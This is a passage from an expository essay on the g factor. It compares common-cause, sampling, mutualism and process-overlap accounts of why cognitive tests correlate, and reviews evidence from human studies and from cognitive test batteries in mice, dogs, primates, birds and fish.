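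Specific deficits are also compatible with g. Arm strength and leg strength correlate across people, but a broken leg doesn't weaken the arms. Similarly, brain damage can remove one ability and leave others intact, even if those abilities correlate strongly in healthy people. These cases do rule out a single organ responsible for all intelligence. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) likewise point out that finding one general factor in people's scores through factor analysis does not imply that the brain has one general-intelligence module.

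The correlations also seem to be weaker among people with high scores, a pattern psychologists call ability differentiation. Spearman reported in 1927 that tests correlated at 0.47 on average among 78 ordinary children, but at 0.78 among 22 children with intellectual disabilities. Part of this pattern may come from tests that are too easy for the best performers, which bunch their scores together and so lower the correlations. If the effect is real, g predicts scores on individual tests least well for people at the top of the human range.

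### Four explanations

Hardly anyone disputes that g exists as a statistical regularity. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the debate is about whether a single capacity underlies it.

Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the common-cause reading with thermometers. Readings from several cheap thermometers in many places will correlate, and factor analysis will recover temperature, which is real and causes all of them. They contrast this with an economic index, which summarizes how companies are doing but doesn't cause their success. If g is like temperature, someone should be able to say what it is. Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory (holding information in mind while using it), control of attention and the working of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. None of these is generally accepted, which van der Maas and colleagues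 regard as the main weakness of the common-cause reading.

#### Overlapping samples

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general capacity. He supposed that the mind contains many elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses some of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same bonds.

Four elements are enough to see how this works. Call them a, b, c and d. Each person either has or lacks each one, with even odds, and having one says nothing about having another. There are four tests, and a person's score on a test is the number of its elements that he or she has:

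| | Elements used | Score of someone who has only a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | b, c, d | 1 |
| Test 2 | a, c, d | 1 |
| Test 3 | a, b, d | 2 |
| Test 4 | a, b, c | 2 |

When two tests use the same number of elements, and the elements are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the tests is the proportion of elements they share. Here any two of the four tests share two of their three elements, so every correlation is 2/3. The leading dimension has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 3, so it accounts for 75% of the total variance. A single factor that correlates at about 0.82 with each test reproduces all of these correlations, so factor analysis would show a very strong g.

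But no element is used in all four tests, and the elements are unrelated. The general factor tracks how many elements a person has. Each element counts in three tests, so a person's total over the four tests is exactly three times that number. With a large pool of elements, each test can even use a random selection. If each test uses half the pool, any two tests will share about half their elements and correlate at about 0.5.

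Van der Maas and colleagues list several objections to this theory, but doubt that the findings behind them are robust. One is that some very narrow tests are closely related to g, although a narrow test should use few elements. Another is that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly, although the tasks are clearly related. A third is that the effects of brain damage can be very specific. Conway and colleagues object that nobody has said what the bonds are, and that the original version of the theory does not explain why tests cluster into broad abilities.

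#### Abilities that help each other grow

In the mutualism model, abilities start out independent and become correlated because each one helps others to develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons better can work out the meanings of more words. Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed the mathematics from models of species that benefit each other. With only two abilities, x₁ and x₂, the first grows at the rate

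dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁Mx₁x₂/K₁.

The first term is growth that slows as x₁ approaches its own limit, K₁, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The constant a₁ sets the speed. The second term is the growth that x₂ adds to x₁, and M is the strength of this effect. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂, and the same holds for x₂ with the subscripts swapped.

Suppose M is 0.25. A person with limits of 10 and 10 ends up with 13.3 on both abilities. A person with limits of 10 and 20 ends up with 16 and 24. The second person ends up higher on the first ability too, though both people have the same limit on it. If the two limits are unrelated across people and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 0.47.

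With more abilities, much weaker links are enough. If each of ten abilities strengthens every other with a strength of just 0.075, the final abilities all correlate at about 0.5. Van der Maas and colleagues show that a positive manifold can arise even when many of the links are missing and a few are harmful. They also prove that a mutualism model with equal links predicts exactly the same correlations as a single common factor related equally to every test. We therefore can't distinguish these two models using correlations from one testing session.

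#### Process overlap

Process overlap theory, proposed by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, is a newer version of Thomson's idea that specifies some of the elements. Each test item requires several processes. Some are specific to one domain, such as verbal or spatial reasoning. Others are executive processes, which direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Many kinds of test require executive processes, but no single process is necessary for every item.

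In Conway and colleagues' formula, strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for weak executive processes. A person has to succeed in each domain separately to solve an item, so the chances multiply. If a puzzle needs both spatial and executive processes, someone with a 90% chance of managing each part solves it 81% of the time. Someone with a 99% chance on the spatial part and 30% on the executive part solves it only about 30% of the time. That person will have similar trouble with a verbal puzzle that needs the same executive processes.

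These executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. The theory can explain why correlations are stronger among low scorers, who fail many different items for the same reason, and why working memory and fluid reasoning are so closely related to g. Conway and colleagues say they do not yet know exactly which executive processes are involved.

### Evidence that could separate them

The four accounts agree about correlations but differ about what should happen when one ability changes.

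| | Why tests correlate | What should follow if one ability improves |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One capacity affects every test | Other tests improve only if the general capacity does |
| Overlapping samples | Tests share elements | Tests that use the improved elements also improve |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Other abilities improve later |
| Process overlap | Many tests share executive processes | Better executive processes help widely, better verbal ones mostly on verbal tests |

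#### Schooling

Schooling raises test scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) with over 600,000 participants, found that each additional year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The gains appeared in every broad category of ability the studies measured.

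The best evidence comes from children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the meta-analysis's estimates by type of study: 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education. It questions whether the last effect exists, because those studies lacked a natural experiment like the school cutoff. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) used the cutoff method with 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory, fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge.

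These broad gains could mean that schooling raises g, or that it teaches many separate skills. Ritchie and colleagues tested these possibilities in their Scottish sample, controlling for intelligence at age 11. In their first model, schooling affected the ten tests only through g. In the second, it affected g and also some tests directly. In the third, it had only direct effects on particular tests. The third model fitted best, with direct effects on seven of the ten tests. The other three were all memory-span tasks, such as repeating digits backwards.

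This result is compatible with the common-cause reading, because Spearman thought that education mainly affects specific abilities and normally has little effect on g. But it shows that IQ can rise without a rise in any general capacity. It also counts slightly against mutualism, since gains in seven skills had almost sixty years to spread to the others. However, nobody randomly assigned these people to longer or shorter schooling, and the study had only one earlier test to adjust for differences between them.

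#### Training working memory

Working memory correlates with g at 0.72 on average, according to Burkart and colleagues, so many researchers hoped that training it would make people more intelligent. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies. Compared with people who did another activity, trained people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they practiced or very similar ones, and by about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. On tests of reasoning, language and arithmetic, they improved by less than 0.1.

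Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report the same pattern for a wider range of training, including chess, music and video games. They combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. The average effect on distantly related abilities was 0.12 standard deviations before adjustments. It fell to zero when they corrected for unpublished results and counted only studies whose control group also did some activity, so that both groups could expect to improve.

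*The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) is a notable exception. The researchers randomly assigned classes of 6- and 7-year-olds to memory training as part of normal lessons. The trained children improved in working memory and also in geometry, fluid IQ and the ability to hold back impulses. One good trial can't outweigh dozens of null results, but most of those studies didn't include training in the school day for children this young.

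The failures are strong evidence that g is not easy to raise, but they distinguish the four accounts less well than expected. If people learn tricks for the practiced task without increasing the capacity behind it, as they may, the common-cause and process-overlap accounts both predict no transfer. Mutualism predicts very little transfer. In the ten-ability example above, raising one ability by 0.3 standard deviations would raise each of the others by about 0.02 directly, and by about 0.06 after all the abilities had finished adjusting to one another, which would take longer than a few weeks of training.

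Thomson's account fits these results, because gains are largest on the tasks most like the practiced one. But Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* that some studies find transfer in one direction only. In one, practice on a memory task helped people process grammar more than practice on grammar helped their memory. Overlap alone does not predict this difference, because the elements two tasks share are the same whichever task is practiced.

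#### The rise of test scores

Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* cites worldwide gains of about 35 points in fluid intelligence and 25 in crystallized intelligence between 1909 and 2013. The rise has since slowed, stopped or reversed in several countries.

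If only one general capacity had risen, scores on each test would have risen in proportion to how closely that test is related to g. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues tested this in *To g or Not to g?* (2026), using data on 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took one or more versions of the same children's intelligence test between 1957 and 1999. Overall scores rose by about three points a decade, but on eight of the eleven subtests the gains were not proportional to the subtest's relation to g. Scores rose more than expected on nonverbal tasks, such as arranging pictures into a story, and less than expected on vocabulary. The departures were small to moderate, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the statistical model with a single general factor did not fit the data well.

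Some researchers call gains of this kind "hollow" because they are not gains in g. Giangrande and colleagues reject the label, noting that losses caused by iodine deficiency and brain injury do not follow g either, and nobody dismisses those as unimportant. More generally, one group can do better than another on almost every test without having more of a single underlying quantity.

The correlations may also have changed over time. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that the positive manifold weakened in Austria between 2005 and 2018 while scores rose. But *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) found rising scores and no weakening among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. That sample had only 204 people, all from highly selected jobs, so the study could easily have missed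 a modest change.

#### Following the same people over time

Mutualism, unlike the other accounts, predicts that a person who is ahead in one ability should later gain more in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this prediction on people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor or one in which reasoning contributes to knowledge but not the reverse.

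This is the best direct evidence for mutualism, but it covers only two abilities over a short period, and something else, such as better schooling, could have improved both. Another study reported that associative learning and fluid intelligence reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren, but a reanalysis published in August 2026, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, found that evidence inconclusive.

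The psychologist Gilles Gignac has a different objection. If abilities become correlated by helping each other develop, g should be weak in small children and grow stronger, but he finds it stable from about age three. Van der Maas and Kan reply that Gignac's main premise is wrong. *Beyond Structure and Change*, from October 2026, suggests that all the existing accounts need revision. It confirms that g describes differences between children at a given time very well, but finds that g doesn't organize change within each child. The links between abilities also varied between stages of development, which the simple mutualism model doesn't allow for.

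#### Genes

Family studies have long suggested that the positive manifold is partly genetic, and whole-genome studies have since found variants associated with many abilities at once. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* fitted a single genetic factor to six traits. The factor correlated at 0.99 with intelligence, 0.88 with executive function and 0.78 with processing speed. The high correlation with intelligence is partly to be expected, because an intelligence score already measures general ability.

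*Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* got a different result with twelve tests from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. A model with a single genetic factor fitted poorly, scoring 0.71 on an index where researchers usually look for at least 0.95. A model with three correlated factors scored 0.96. The two most closely related factors correlated at 0.65, so they share much of their genetic influence, but far from all of it.

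The common-cause reading predicts shared genes, but the other accounts can explain them too. A gene that affects one of Thomson's elements will affect every test that uses that element. Under mutualism, a gene that raises the limit on one ability will eventually raise the others a little. To favor the common cause over these accounts, researchers would have to show how the genes work, but *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* describes the biological mechanisms that abilities share as still "relatively elusive".

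The accounts are also compatible. Van der Maas and colleagues think that overlap, mutual help and some central processes may all contribute, and they have proposed a model that combines them. On present evidence, a combination seems more likely than a single cause, though no study has measured how much each contributes.

### Why human g is not a scale for all minds

Whatever causes g, it predicts school grades, job performance and even health, so it is still useful for comparing people. Its limits as a scale would remain even if the common-cause reading were correct.

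The g factor has no zero point. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to others of the same age, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The reference group also changes. Publishers periodically reset the average of their tests to 100, so with average performance rising three points a decade, a performance that scored 100 in 1950 would have scored about 85 in 2000. IQ can't measure how far a machine is above human level, because its units come from the spread of human scores and don't extend beyond that range.

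Another limit is that g describes differences within one species. Before using a test to compare two groups, psychologists check that its items work the same way in both, which is called measurement invariance. Warne and Burningham would not compare human societies without that check, and it is much harder to satisfy when the minds are built differently. For example, people who can repeat longer strings of digits backwards also tend to be better at reasoning. A one-line computer program can reverse a million digits, but its score is no evidence of whether it can reason, because it doesn't use the processes that people use. To learn whether chimpanzees or computer programs have a general factor of their own, researchers have to test many chimpanzees or many programs and calculate the correlations within that group.

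## Test batteries within animal species

To look for a general factor in animals, researchers give many members of one species the same set of tasks and correlate the scores, as psychologists do with people. The tasks depend on what the species can do. For example, pigeons peck at a touchscreen, and fish choose between two plastic plates.

These studies can show whether animals that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do, but they can't show whether one species is smarter than another. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), a study of small South American monkeys called cotton-top tamarins, explains that species averages can correlate even when the abilities don't share a mechanism. Only differences between members of one species can show whether their abilities depend on common mechanisms.

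### What can look like general intelligence

Most animal tasks use food as a reward, so a hungry animal has a reason to try harder at all of them. A bold animal approaches strange equipment sooner and so gets more done. Hunger and boldness could each make scores correlate across tasks even if the underlying mental abilities were unrelated. They can also affect which animals produce any data. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, let 200 pheasant chicks enter a testing arena when they chose, and only 31 completed every trial of all nine tasks.

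The tasks may also be less varied than they look. Many test associative learning, which means learning that a certain cue or action brings a reward. In reversal learning, a common example, the researcher moves the reward to the option that used to be wrong. A battery of such tasks could produce a strong factor that reflects only one kind of learning. In 2019 van Horik, Langley and colleagues gave up to 187 pheasants four related color problems and found a single factor, which they attributed to associative learning.

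Small samples produce correlations by chance. With 22 animals, two unrelated tasks will show a correlation stronger than 0.42, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. A battery of five tasks has ten pairs, so at least one such correlation is fairly likely.

Noise, by contrast, mostly makes correlations between abilities look weaker than they are, as when an animal's score depends heavily on its mood that morning. Weak correlations may therefore mean that the animals have no general factor or that the tests are poor, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

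### Mice, dogs and primates

The longest series of experiments comes from Louis Matzel and colleagues, who gave laboratory mice five tasks, each involving a different kind of learning. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, summarize the results. Performance correlated positively across all five tasks, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance. Mice that did well on the battery also did better on tests of working memory, a pattern also found in people. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, combined studies of 1,144 mice by Michael Galsworthy, Matzel and others, and found that the first factor accounted for less of the variance, 27% on average.

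Motivation is still a possible explanation. Van Horik and colleagues note that mice that explore more also tend to learn better. Curiosity might help a mouse learn, or nervous mice might just do badly on every test.

A more varied battery gave a similar result in dogs. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) tested 129 dogs, about half of them mixed breeds, on seven cognitive tasks. They repeated the battery with some of the dogs and dropped the measures that gave inconsistent results, such as following a pointing hand. The remaining measures formed two factors. One covered persistence with a food toy, getting food out of a box and remembering where food was hidden, and the other covered two tasks in which the dog had to learn which behavior earned a treat. Scores on the two factors correlated at 0.47.

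A single factor across all these measures accounted for 30% of the variance. (Bognár and colleagues call this common variance, but their published loadings imply that it is total variance.) Removing the effect of age lowered the share only to 28%, so the factor does not arise mainly from older dogs doing worse at everything. Appetite is harder to rule out as an explanation, because persistence with the food toy was the measure most closely related to the problem-solving group, and dogs that are keener on food may persist longer.

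The results for chimpanzees are mixed. William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 of them, found a general factor and concluded that chimpanzee intelligence is heritable. That factor accounts for 19% of the variance in Woodley of Menie and colleagues' table. Esther Herrmann and colleagues, in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010), gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. Both species had a separate factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one other factor for all the remaining tasks, while the children had two, one for physical problems and one for social ones.

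This result doesn't show that chimpanzees lack general intelligence, because the analysis didn't produce a single factor for the children either, even though g is well established in humans. Either two-year-olds are too young to show g clearly, or this battery and method are not good at detecting it.

The tamarin study did find a general factor. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, mention that the tamarins' number task contributed positively to it, although basic number sense does not seem to be related to g in people.

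When Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017, they judged it firmer for rodents than for primates. In a reply, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch objected that positive correlations between all the tests do not show that a species has general intelligence, though Arden had herself reported a general factor in border collies in 2016. Godfrey Thomson raised the same objection about people. It applies more strongly to animals, since a mouse can't tell us whether it failed a maze because it was confused or wasn't hungry.

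### Pigeons and pheasants

Some of the largest factors reported come from wild birds. In Woodley of Menie and colleagues' table, a single factor accounts for 65% of the variance among 46 Australian magpies and 35% among 16 New Zealand robins. Studies of captive birds, where researchers control more of the conditions, have given less clear results.

Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on four tasks. The birds learned which animal picture went with which food picture, adapted to repeated reversals of a reward, remembered a color for up to eight seconds, and pecked at a light as soon as it came on. Picture matching correlated with reaction speed, and memory correlated with reversal learning, but the two pairs were largely unrelated, and not all the correlations among the tasks were positive. Older birds reacted more slowly and needed more sessions to learn the pictures, so aging may explain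 the correlation between those two tasks.

When Flaim and Blaisdell left out reaction speed, the four remaining measures all correlated positively with the leading dimension, which accounted for about 45% of the total variance. They excluded speed because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon takes to decide from the time it takes to move its head. They read the result as some evidence for a factor like g, but the evidence is weak. Two of the four measures came from the same memory task, and picture matching correlated with the supposedly general dimension at only 0.25 or 0.16, depending on when in training they measured memory.

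The 2018 pheasant study shows how much results can depend on the choice of tasks. Van Horik and colleagues raised the chicks under identical conditions from hatching, so differences in experience should have mattered less than in wild birds. The tasks included two color problems that differed only in the colors, each followed by a reversal. If these tasks measured stable abilities, the same birds should have done well on both versions, but scores on the two color problems correlated at −0.07 and scores on the two reversals at 0.13. Only four of the battery's 36 correlations were statistically significant, and one of those was negative.

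To test for a general factor, the researchers shuffled the scores a thousand times and checked whether the real data produced a larger factor than the shuffled data usually did. The real data did not when all nine tasks were included. The researchers then tried every possible set of six tasks. Of the 84 sets, 14 gave a significant factor, which accounted for 29 to 36% of the variance, about the same share that studies of other species report for g. Only one of the 14 sets met the standard assumptions of factor analysis.

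Even that factor doesn't look like general intelligence. In one of the tasks, the bird had to stop pecking at the wall of a transparent tube and go around to the open end to reach a worm inside. Birds with high scores on the factor were quick to grab food and to learn a reversal, but they did worse on this task, where they kept pecking at the plastic. A researcher who happened to choose one of the successful sets and looked only at the share of variance explained could have reported a general factor in pheasants.

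### How strong the correlations are

The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020). They collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. Aellen and colleagues report that the correlations were significantly positive in all four mammal species in the analysis and in five of the seven bird species.

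A correlation of 0.185 between two tasks is positive but weak. It means that in a randomly chosen pair of animals, the one that does better on the first task also does better on the second about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Even correlations this weak can produce a factor that looks substantial. If five tests all correlate at 0.185, the leading dimension has an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.185 = 1.74, or 35% of the total variance. This is further below the 43% in the Scottish study of older people than it looks, because that study used ten tests, and having fewer tests raises the share that the leading dimension would have even if the tests were unrelated. With k unrelated tests, that share is 1/k, and somewhat more in a small sample because chance correlations always add to it.

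| Animals | Measures | Leading dimension's share of total variance | Share for unrelated measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory mice (Matzel) | 5 | 38–43% | 20% |
| Pigeons, all tasks | 5 | 36% | 20% |
| Pigeons, without reaction speed | 4 | 44–45% | 25% |
| Cleaner fish | 3 | 38.5% | 33% |

This is one of Poirier and colleagues' arguments against dimension reduction, the family of methods that compress many scores into a few components or factors. They say these methods can give spurious results when misapplied, and can hide the ecological and evolutionary causes of differences between animals. They prefer mixed models, which estimate the correlation between each pair of abilities directly while accounting for other influences on the scores. If researchers know which animals are related, these models can also separate genetic causes from others. Poirier and colleagues reanalyzed a data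 set in which the animals' family relationships were known, and found genetic associations between abilities that compressing the scores would have hidden.

*Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* (2020) applied a mixed model to four abilities in pheasants and reported correlations from −0.17 to 0.24, with large margins of error. The leading dimension still accounted for 35% of the variance, and one of the four abilities was negatively related to it.

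Woodley of Menie and colleagues object to relying on the average correlation, because unreliable tests weaken correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. They think low reliability probably explains most of the weakness in the correlations that Poirier and colleagues found.

Animals' scores on cognitive tests are not very repeatable, which can make the correlations between tests look weaker than they are. In *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species. They compared animals' scores on the same task at different times, and on different tasks meant to measure the same ability. Average repeatability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals, was between 0.15 and 0.28. If both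 tests in a pair had a repeatability of 0.28, an observed correlation of 0.185 would imply a true correlation of 0.66, which is as strong as many correlations between human tests.

But at a repeatability of 0.15, the same formula gives a correlation of 1.23, which is impossible because correlations can't exceed 1. The two meta-analyses drew on different sets of tests, so their averages can't simply be combined. The correction also doesn't separate intelligence from appetite. If hunger makes two scores correlate, removing the noise will make the effect of hunger look stronger too.

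Larger samples would help with some of this, and most studies are far too small. A researcher needs about 227 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.185 at the usual significance level. With 22 animals the chance is about 13%, and any correlation that reaches significance will be more than twice the true size. Half of the 12 species in Woodley of Menie and colleagues' table had samples of 31 animals or fewer. If researchers are more likely to publish significant results, as happens in many fields, the published correlations will be too high on average.

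### One set of fish, two conclusions

Cleaner fish live on coral reefs and eat parasites off larger fish. They do remarkably well on some mental tasks for their size. Aellen and colleagues caught 80 females near Lizard Island on the Great Barrier Reef and got complete results from 69. The fish had to learn which of two options earned food and then adjust when the options were switched, reach food by swimming around a transparent barrier without bumping into it, and choose whichever of two plates had more black squares. A fourth task, tracking hidden objects, was too hard for them.

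The three correlations were 0.03, −0.14 and −0.05. Two tasks counted positively toward the leading dimension, and the number task counted negatively. In a separate test of self-control, a fish got more food if it ate flakes before the prawn it preferred. Scores on this test correlated at −0.28 with scores on the barrier task, which was also meant to measure self-control.

Aellen and colleagues concluded that cleaner fish show no general factor, and suggested that brain size may explain this. Relative to body size, mammals and birds have brains about ten times as large as those of fish, and the extra tissue may support a central system used in many tasks. If they are right, having a brain doesn't automatically produce a positive manifold, contrary to what some critics of g suppose. They call the study preliminary because it covered one species and three tasks.

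Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalyzed the same scores and found what they describe as a factor like general cognitive ability. They averaged each fish's ranks on the tasks and correlated each task with that average. The correlations were all about 0.5 to 0.6, and the factor accounted for 29.9% of the variance. When they added the flakes-and-prawn test, it accounted for 19.3%. They found no significant difference between this result and the average for 12 other species.

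The trouble is that each task is part of the average, so its score would tend to correlate with the average even if the tasks had nothing in common. With three unrelated tasks, each would correlate with the average at 0.58, and the "factor" would account for 33% of the variance. With four, it would account for 25%. The cleaner fish fell below both figures because their correlations were slightly negative overall. The comparison with other species has the same flaw, since four columns of random numbers would have come even closer to the average than the fish did.

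Woodley of Menie and colleagues acknowledge that their factor contains less variance than a single task does, and that it doesn't correlate with the leading dimension in the original analysis. They also make a fair criticism of the number task, on which the fish varied so little that a real correlation would have been hard to see.

The data on cleaner fish show no sign of a general factor, but they are too limited to rule one out in cleaner fish, let alone in fish generally. Woodley of Menie and colleagues cite a study of 80 guppies by Prentice and colleagues in which a single factor accounted for 57% of the variance across learning tasks. If that result is reliable, the difference between fish and mammals can't be as simple as Aellen and colleagues suggest.

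### Whether it helps in the wild

Human g predicts health, so a similar factor in animals might help them survive or breed. However, a brain that uses a lot of energy could also be a burden.

Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert, where the mice must survive a dry summer before they can breed. The researchers measured attention to a moving light, opening lids to get food, escaping from a box to reach the nest, learning which of two doors was open, relearning after a switch, and going around a barrier. No two tasks correlated significantly. The leading dimension accounted for 20% of the variance, compared with the 17% expected from six unrelated measures, and it did not predict survival.

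Some single abilities did predict how long the mice lived. Mice that were better at escaping from the box or going around the barrier lived longer, and so did males that were better at relearning. Mice that were better at opening lids died sooner, perhaps because the boldest animals take more risks for food. These links are uncertain. Rochais and colleagues ran 24 tests for them, so about one should have been significant by chance. Four were significant, all narrowly, and the barrier result rests on only 31 mice.

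*General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022) found that wild southern pied babblers with better general performance raised fewer chicks that left the nest, rather than more. This could be a real trade-off, in which birds that invest more in their brains have less left for their chicks. But performance also fell as females got older, so the link may instead arise because older females are more experienced mothers.

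## Comparisons between species

To find out whether chimpanzees are more intelligent than macaques, researchers have to give both species the same tests or compare their behavior in the wild, because correlations within a species can't show how it compares with another.

Psychologists once thought they knew roughly how species would rank in intelligence. The ladder that Kelly rejects goes back to Aristotle, and versions of it survived in psychology long after Darwin. In 1958 Harry Harlow, known for his experiments on monkeys, proposed that animals' ability to solve learning problems would roughly match their positions on the "phylogenetic scale," which placed fish below mammals.

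In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that evolution has no such scale. The ladder treats living fish as an early stage of living mammals, but the two are distant cousins. Tests on a goldfish, a rat and a monkey therefore can't show the steps by which monkey intelligence evolved. Most biologists accept this objection. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, describe every living species as the endpoint of its own line. But *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, argues that evolution can bring improvement and that a modified ladder, based on levels of complexity, is still useful.

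Hodos and Campbell's argument, like Kelly's version of it, is about ancestry rather than ability. If one species did better than another on every test, it would rank higher however the two were related.

### Studies that find a general dimension

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, agree that ranking animals on one scale of intelligence is flawed. They argue that one group of animals could still be better than another at a wide range of unrelated problems. To test this, they collected laboratory results on 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species) and nine kinds of problem. In one, the animal had to work out which way to move a piece of food to get it off a bent wire. They compared genera only when researchers had used almost the same procedure on animals of similar experience.

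The genera differed in overall performance, and great apes did better than other primates. No genus did especially well at one kind of problem compared with its overall level. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single dimension correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. This figure can't be compared directly with the shares of variance in human studies.

The data behind this result are thin. Deaner and colleagues compared 24 genera using 30 test procedures, but fewer than one in six of the possible combinations of genus and procedure had a result. Eight genera appeared in only one procedure. One of these, the leaf-eating monkey genus *Presbytis*, came first in its only test, but one test can't show that an animal is good at everything. The blogger Dienekes (2006), in *Apes are smarter than monkeys*, lists *Presbytis* among the top five genera in the final ranking, with orangutans, chimpanzees,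 spider monkeys and gorillas. Deaner and colleagues also usually recorded a tie when two genera did better on different problems within a procedure, which hid some of the evidence for separate abilities.

In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behavior, learning from one another, using tools and extracting hidden food. They also used an existing collection of reports of deception. Across 62 species, one dimension accounted for 65% of the variance in these five measures. If every pair of measures correlated equally, each correlation would be about 0.56. Burkart and colleagues report that the same dimension correlated with brain size and with Deaner and colleagues' ranking. The agreement between the two studies is useful because their methods were so different.

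Counts of reported tool use help little in ranking most primate genera, because nearly all of them score close to zero. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* notes that three genera (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) account for 96% of recorded tool use in primates. They still lead when the counts are corrected for how much researchers have studied each species. Tool use is also an uncertain sign of general ability. Chimpanzees use many more tools in the wild than bonobos do, but experiments have not shown that chimpanzees are clearly more intelligent.

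Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, extended the analysis to 69 species. One dimension accounted for almost 62% of the total variance, and the abilities most closely related to it differed most between species and seemed to have evolved fastest. They concluded that natural selection had acted mainly on general intelligence. Four of the five measures came from Reader's data, so this isn't independent support for Reader's result. The conclusion about selection also rests on a pattern across only five abilities.

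A broader set of behaviors produced two dimensions instead of one. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, recorded which of 11 behaviors were present in well-studied primates from 68 genera. The first dimension accounted for 52% of the total variance and covered the five behaviors in Reader's study, along with forming coalitions and breaking up fights. The second accounted for 24% and mostly covered cooperation in raising young. Shultz and Dunbar interpret the first as a continuum of flexible, general ability, although they admit that nobody knows what kind of thinking many of these behaviors require.

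In another large study, published in 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals of 36 species, including apes, monkeys, dogs, rodents and birds. One was the transparent-tube task that van Horik and colleagues later gave to pheasants. In the other, the animal watched the experimenter move food from a place where it had found food before, and had to stop searching the old place. Species with larger brains generally did better, and absolute brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to the body. Two years later, however, Can Kabadayi and colleagues reported that ravens did about as well as great apes on the tube test, despite having far smaller brains. Because both tests measure self-control, even a perfect ranking of species on them would not be a ranking of intelligence.

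None of these results shows that a single mental capacity causes the differences. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait that evolution can act on. Separate abilities can evolve together if the same way of life favors all of them. For example, living in large groups might favor both social coordination and reasoning by analogy. But we can rank two species without knowing the cause if one leads in every domain.

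### Studies that find separate abilities

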